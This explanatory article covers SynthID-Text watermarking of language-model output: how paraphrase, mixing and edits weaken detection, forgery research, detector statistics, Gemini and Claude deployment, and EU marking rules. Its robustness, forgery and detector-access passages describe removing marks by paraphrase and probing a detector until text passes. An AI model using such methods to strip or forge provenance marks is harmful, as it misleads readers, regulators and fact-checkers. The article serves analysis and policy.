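The disagreement about Gumbel sampling may come partly from the choice of score, since He, Shang and colleagues did not use the trained Bayesian detector. But Jiang and colleagues did use it in a test on paraphrased text, and Gumbel sampling still did slightly better. Fernandez and colleagues also found that Gumbel sampling gave the best balance of detection and quality under ordinary sampling. SynthID-Text gives more varied answers, however, so it can be the better choice for a chatbot even if its watermark is somewhat harder to detect.

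### Edits, mixing and paraphrase

Since each replaced token can spoil the evidence at five positions, replacing 10% of the tokens at random leaves about 59% of positions intact ($0.9^5$), and replacing 20% leaves about 33%. A long, varied text can still be detected after losing that much. In tests at a temperature of 1.0, with a 1% false positive rate, He, Shang and colleagues missed 2.9% of 250-token SynthID-Text passages after deleting a tenth of the words and 6.0% after deleting a fifth. When they replaced words with synonyms in 300-token passages, they missed 2.3% and 5.5%.

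Mixing marked text with other writing makes the mark harder to detect. *TextSeal* inserted 400-token marked answers into longer Wikipedia texts. Tests on the whole document stopped finding a significant signal at about 4,000 tokens, when a tenth of the text was marked. A search through smaller sections still found *TextSeal*'s own watermark in documents of 12,000 tokens. Such a search needs a reliable p-value for every section, which is another reason to prefer the weighted mean over the Bayesian score.

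Paraphrasing does much more damage than light editing because it changes words throughout the text. In tests by Dathathri and colleagues, cited by Jovanović and colleagues, detection of paraphrased 1,000-token texts had an area under the curve of about 0.7. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.7 means that some of the watermark survived, but a detector may still miss most marked texts if its threshold is strict enough to avoid false accusations. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that on paraphrased 400-token texts from Llama-2-7B, the Bayesian score had an area under the curve of 0.79 but detected only 26% of the marked texts at a 1% false positive rate.

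Nemecek and colleagues found an even larger drop. They first tested five marked texts from Gemma-2-9b-it. The detector recognised four of the originals but none of GPT-4o's ten paraphrases and summaries of them. In the larger test of 500 texts, paraphrasing by a specialised model cut the detection rate from 86.6% to 6.4%.

After the texts were summarised, the detector flagged 32.9% of the marked ones, but also 27.5% of the unmarked ones. The false positive rate was probably this high because the summaries were short. The threshold was still 0.515, as for the original texts, and chance alone would push more than a fifth of unmarked 20-token summaries over it. A detector therefore needs a higher threshold for shorter texts, or p-values, which take length into account.

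In another experiment, Nemecek and colleagues had a second model paraphrase the marked texts while adding its own red-green watermark. Detectors found the SynthID-Text watermark in 4.8% of the paraphrased texts and the second watermark in 43.2%. When several models rewrite a text in turn, any watermark that survives is therefore most likely the last one added.

The effect of translation is less well measured. Han, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* that translating a text into another language and back significantly weakens detection, as does paraphrasing it or mixing it with other text. They propose a hybrid called SynGuard, which ties part of the watermark to the text's meaning instead of its exact words.

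### Forged marks

A forged watermark could make text, such as a threat or a libel, look as if a company's model had written it. Jovanović and colleagues found SynthID-Text harder to forge than earlier red-green schemes but easier to remove by paraphrasing. Both results are partly due to the compromise over window length described earlier. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites research that found a similar conflict between robustness and resistance to forgery in watermarks generally.

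The ETH Zurich researchers also found that forged marks can leave statistical traces that distinguish them from real ones, particularly when there is plenty of text to examine. They tested only one way of forging the mark, so other methods might leave fewer traces.

### What a result proves

Suppose a university tests 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are marked, with a detector that has a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. It correctly flags 900 marked texts and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 unmarked ones, so about 91% of its flags are right. If only 100 of the texts were marked, the same detector would produce 90 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. The chance that a flagged student is innocent therefore depends partly on how common marked texts are, and it can be much higher than the 1% false positive rate.

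A stricter threshold reduces false accusations, but the detector also misses more marked texts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only nine of the 9,000 unmarked texts. Nemecek and colleagues note that measuring such a low rate takes roughly 3,000 unmarked texts. Paraphrasing makes the results much worse. After paraphrasing, Nemecek and colleagues measured flag rates of 6.4% for marked texts and 2.4% for unmarked ones. If all 10,000 texts were paraphrased, the detector would, at those rates, correctly flag 64 of the 1,000 marked texts and wrongly flag 216 of the 9,000 unmarked ones.

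Even a correct flag shows little about how someone used the model. He, Zhao and colleagues point out that a positive result for a whole document does not show how much of it is marked or which passages the model wrote. Their method gives a guaranteed minimum for the marked share of any passage a reader selects, even one chosen because it looks suspicious. But a person who wrote an essay in Polish and had a model translate it could still get a strong positive result, although the ideas and arguments were their own.

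A negative result is even weaker evidence. A person may have written the text, but it may also be short, predictable or paraphrased, or come from a model that has no watermark or uses a different key.

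## Deployment and the rules on marking AI-generated text

### Gemini and Claude

Google at first marked text only in the Gemini app and on its website. Companies that build products on Gemini use a separate developer interface, or API, and Google's overview of SynthID did not mention text marking there. In 2026, the maker of a small European game whose scenes Gemini writes asked on Google's developer forum, in a thread titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, whether text from the API was marked. If it was not, the game would need its own mark to comply with EU law. The person who first replied gave a wrong answer, then checked with "the team" and wrote that text from the API does carry the watermark, as does text from Google AI Studio, where developers try out models, and from Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google therefore probably now marks Gemini's text wherever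 people use it, but a forum post that reverses an earlier one is weak evidence for a business that may have to prove its compliance to a regulator.

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which the company updates, now lists 19 models with the watermark, from the old Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The watermark covers text from the Claude apps, the coding tool Claude Code and the API, as well as text from supported models used through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

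Six older models, including Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or either of two cutoffs for unlikely tokens, top_k and top_p. Anthropic doesn't explain why. Lowering these settings reduces the randomness that any watermark needs, but that would affect the newer models too, so there is probably another cause.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, although the law that prompted the change is European. It says that it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region and is still looking at alternatives. It also says that the watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. That fits the basic design of SynthID-Text, in which a mark is only present or absent. But a provider could in principle tell customers apart by giving each a different key, so users have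 to rely on Anthropic's statement that it doesn't.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. It has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, and violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that companies outside the EU must also comply if people use their systems' output there.

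The European Commission (2026) interprets the article in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published on 20 July. Providers must mark their output and give people who come across it a way to detect the mark, so a watermark that only the company can check does not comply. The marking and detection must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. "Robust" means that detection still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks. SynthID-Text does not meet that standard when someone paraphrases the text, so compliance for text depends heavily on what counts as "technically feasible".

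The marking rule in the guidelines does not cover very short outputs such as single words and image captions, source code (including comments that are an integral part of it), or messages that only machines read. The guidelines also exempt spelling and grammar corrections, minor stylistic polishing and translations, on the grounds that these do not substantially alter the original. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

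Claude's watermark also appears in some text that EU law does not require to be marked. Anthropic says that translations carry it, since Claude chooses every word, and that it can appear in code comments. This happens because the company applies the watermark at the level of the model, which picks tokens in the same way whether the user has asked for an essay or a translation. To exempt translations, Anthropic's software would first have to detect them.

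### The Code of Practice

The Act does not prescribe a technique. Providers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts drafted it in a process with more than 187 participants. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade national authorities that its own measures are good enough.

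The Code requires at least two layers of marking for most content, usually signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text copied out of a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens but need not watermark shorter text. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a briefing by a Portuguese law firm, adds that logging (keeping a record of a system's output) also suits text but does not satisfy the law by itself.

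The 200-token threshold is sensible for open-ended prose. But He, Shang and colleagues failed to detect most watermarked texts of that length when they were generated at low temperatures, so a provider could watermark an answer as the Code requires and still be unable to detect the watermark.

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as Bulgari and Iberdrola, signed only the section on visible labels, which applies to organisations that use AI systems. OpenAI had held back its own text watermark for years, but by signing it has committed itself to marking longer texts. The Code doesn't oblige it to use SynthID-Text or any other specific method.

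Google signed the Code on 24 July. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) presented the decision as support for the responsible use of AI in Europe, but the trade site PPC Land (2026) found the announcement openly critical of the rules in places. Google had been blunter in its comments on the Code's second draft, which are in the German parliament's lobby register. It objected that many provisions lacked a clear basis in the AI Act and were disproportionate or uncertain. The final version relaxed some of these provisions. For example, Freshfields notes that a publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video, which the second draft required, is now one of several options.

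China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. They require hidden labels in file metadata and, in many cases, a visible notice, but only encourage watermarks in the content itself. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. It does not cover text, so neither law would have obliged Anthropic to watermark Claude's prose.

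### Who can check a text

Each provider's key detects only that provider's watermark. A test with Anthropic's key estimates how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text, but gives no information about Gemini or ChatGPT. Most people still can't run this test, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic plans to widen access to its detector, but for now offers it in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some businesses that have to check their own Claude output.

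Pictures are much easier to check than text. On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, after more than a year of limited testing. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that it detects watermarks in photos, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Simons does not mention text, so a reader can use the site to check a news photo but not the article that goes with it.

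This difference partly reflects the Code. Providers must normally offer users a free detector, but PLMJ explains that the Code restricts less reliable tools to specialists, and gives watermark detection in free-form text as an example. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which require providers to make detection available to anyone who might be exposed to the content. The guidelines also call for standard detectors that ideally run on a person's own device.

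One argument for opening text detectors is that the law is meant to let people distinguish AI-generated content from other content. Closed detectors may also be unfair, because a student whom a university accuses on the basis of a detector result can't repeat the test or run it on old essays to see how often it is wrong. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says open interfaces would let outside developers build tools that check media automatically, whereas fact-checkers now have to upload images by hand to each provider's system.

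Much of the case for restricting access to detectors comes from how SynthID-Text works. It uses the same secret key to add the mark and to detect it, so anyone who obtained the key could put Claude's mark on text that Claude never wrote. Running the detector on the provider's servers protects the key, but someone who can submit unlimited texts could reword a passage bit by bit until the detector no longer flags it. With enough attempts, they might also learn which combinations of words score well and use them in a forgery. Members of the public may also take a positive result as proof of cheating when the writer only asked Claude for a translation.

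The risk to the key is a good reason not to put a SynthID-Text detector on everyone's device. It is a weaker argument against a public website that limits daily searches and explains the results clearly. Such a site would give little extra help to people who want to remove the watermark, because a single paraphrase often removes it. The limit would also make forgery harder while still letting a student easily check one essay.

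Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people don't have to try each one in turn. The options Freshfields lists include a standard interface that forwards each query to the right detector, a shared detector run by a group of signatories, and a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. A signpost would be hard to add to plain text because it would have to be a second watermark that anyone could read, and probably imitate.

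False positives would also add up in a shared service. If it tested every text against ten providers' keys, and each test had a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 10% of unmarked texts. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each test would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and would therefore miss more marked texts.

Interoperability would not show outsiders how accurate the detectors are. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday argue that watermarking needs common technical standards, independent audits and enforcement, or it may amount to little more than symbolic compliance. The present system is still some way from this. Garina notes that there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet, so providers initially rely on internal testing and industry practice. The Code allows but does not require them to bring in independent experts. Anthropic's two public explanations of its watermark give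 neither a false positive rate nor a minimum length for a reliable result, so a school could not use them to estimate how often students would be falsely accused.

### Watermarks and disinformation

The European Commission hopes that marks on AI-generated content will help limit disinformation. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. According to the Commission, machine-readable marks could help them find and label AI-generated material. Fact-checkers and researchers could also trace a suspicious text to a cooperating provider, which might then search its records for the account responsible.

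This will be difficult for text. Many social media posts are shorter than 200 tokens, so the Code does not require a watermark in them. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks and make them identifiable, but Article 50(2) places its duties on the companies that provide AI systems. Uuk summarises a POLITICO report in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge says that these companies will need to work with platforms to make the marks visible to users.

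A propagandist can also choose a model without a watermark. On 18 November, the Code's list of signatories did not include the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, or Elon Musk's xAI. These companies may comply with the law in other ways, but people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Others could have Claude write an article and a model without a watermark paraphrase it. If readers come to expect a mark on everything AI writes, unmarked propaganda may seem more trustworthy.

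A watermark also doesn't show whether a text is true. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press releases that people write themselves and then ask Claude to clean up, translate or format, all of which could end up with an AI signature. The worry about cleaning up is probably exaggerated, since light corrections give the model few words to watermark. But a translated press release could carry a strong mark even if it were entirely accurate, and a false story that a person wrote without AI would carry none.

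This could harm honest publishers. Pasquarelli cites evidence that people engage much less with media when they learn that AI produced it. If platforms labelled every marked text in the same way, accurate news translated by AI would needlessly lose readers.

Supporters of watermarking reply that it is one signal among several. Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive", and the Commission's guidelines allow providers to combine watermarks with metadata, logs and other techniques. Someone investigating a disinformation campaign would also look at who owned the websites, when the accounts first appeared and which of them copied each other. The watermark adds evidence that stays in the text when it moves to another site and does not depend on the publisher's honesty. EU law separately requires visible labels on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public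 interest. It exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility, though the invisible mark can remain in that text.

The watermark may also be more useful for studying a whole campaign than for judging a single article. In the test by Nemecek and colleagues, paraphrasing made the detector nearly useless for any one text. But suppose a network of websites publishes 1,000 paraphrased articles. At the rates they measured, the detector should flag about 64 of them if a watermarked model wrote the originals, and about 24 if one didn't, with a standard deviation of only about five around the 24. Finding 64 flags would therefore be strong evidence that someone had used the model across the network.

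The calculation assumes that the articles are independent and similar to the texts in the original test. Copied paragraphs or an unusual house style could produce many more false positives. Claude had no watermark before August 2026, so an investigator looking for its mark could check for these errors by running the detector on articles that the same websites published before then.
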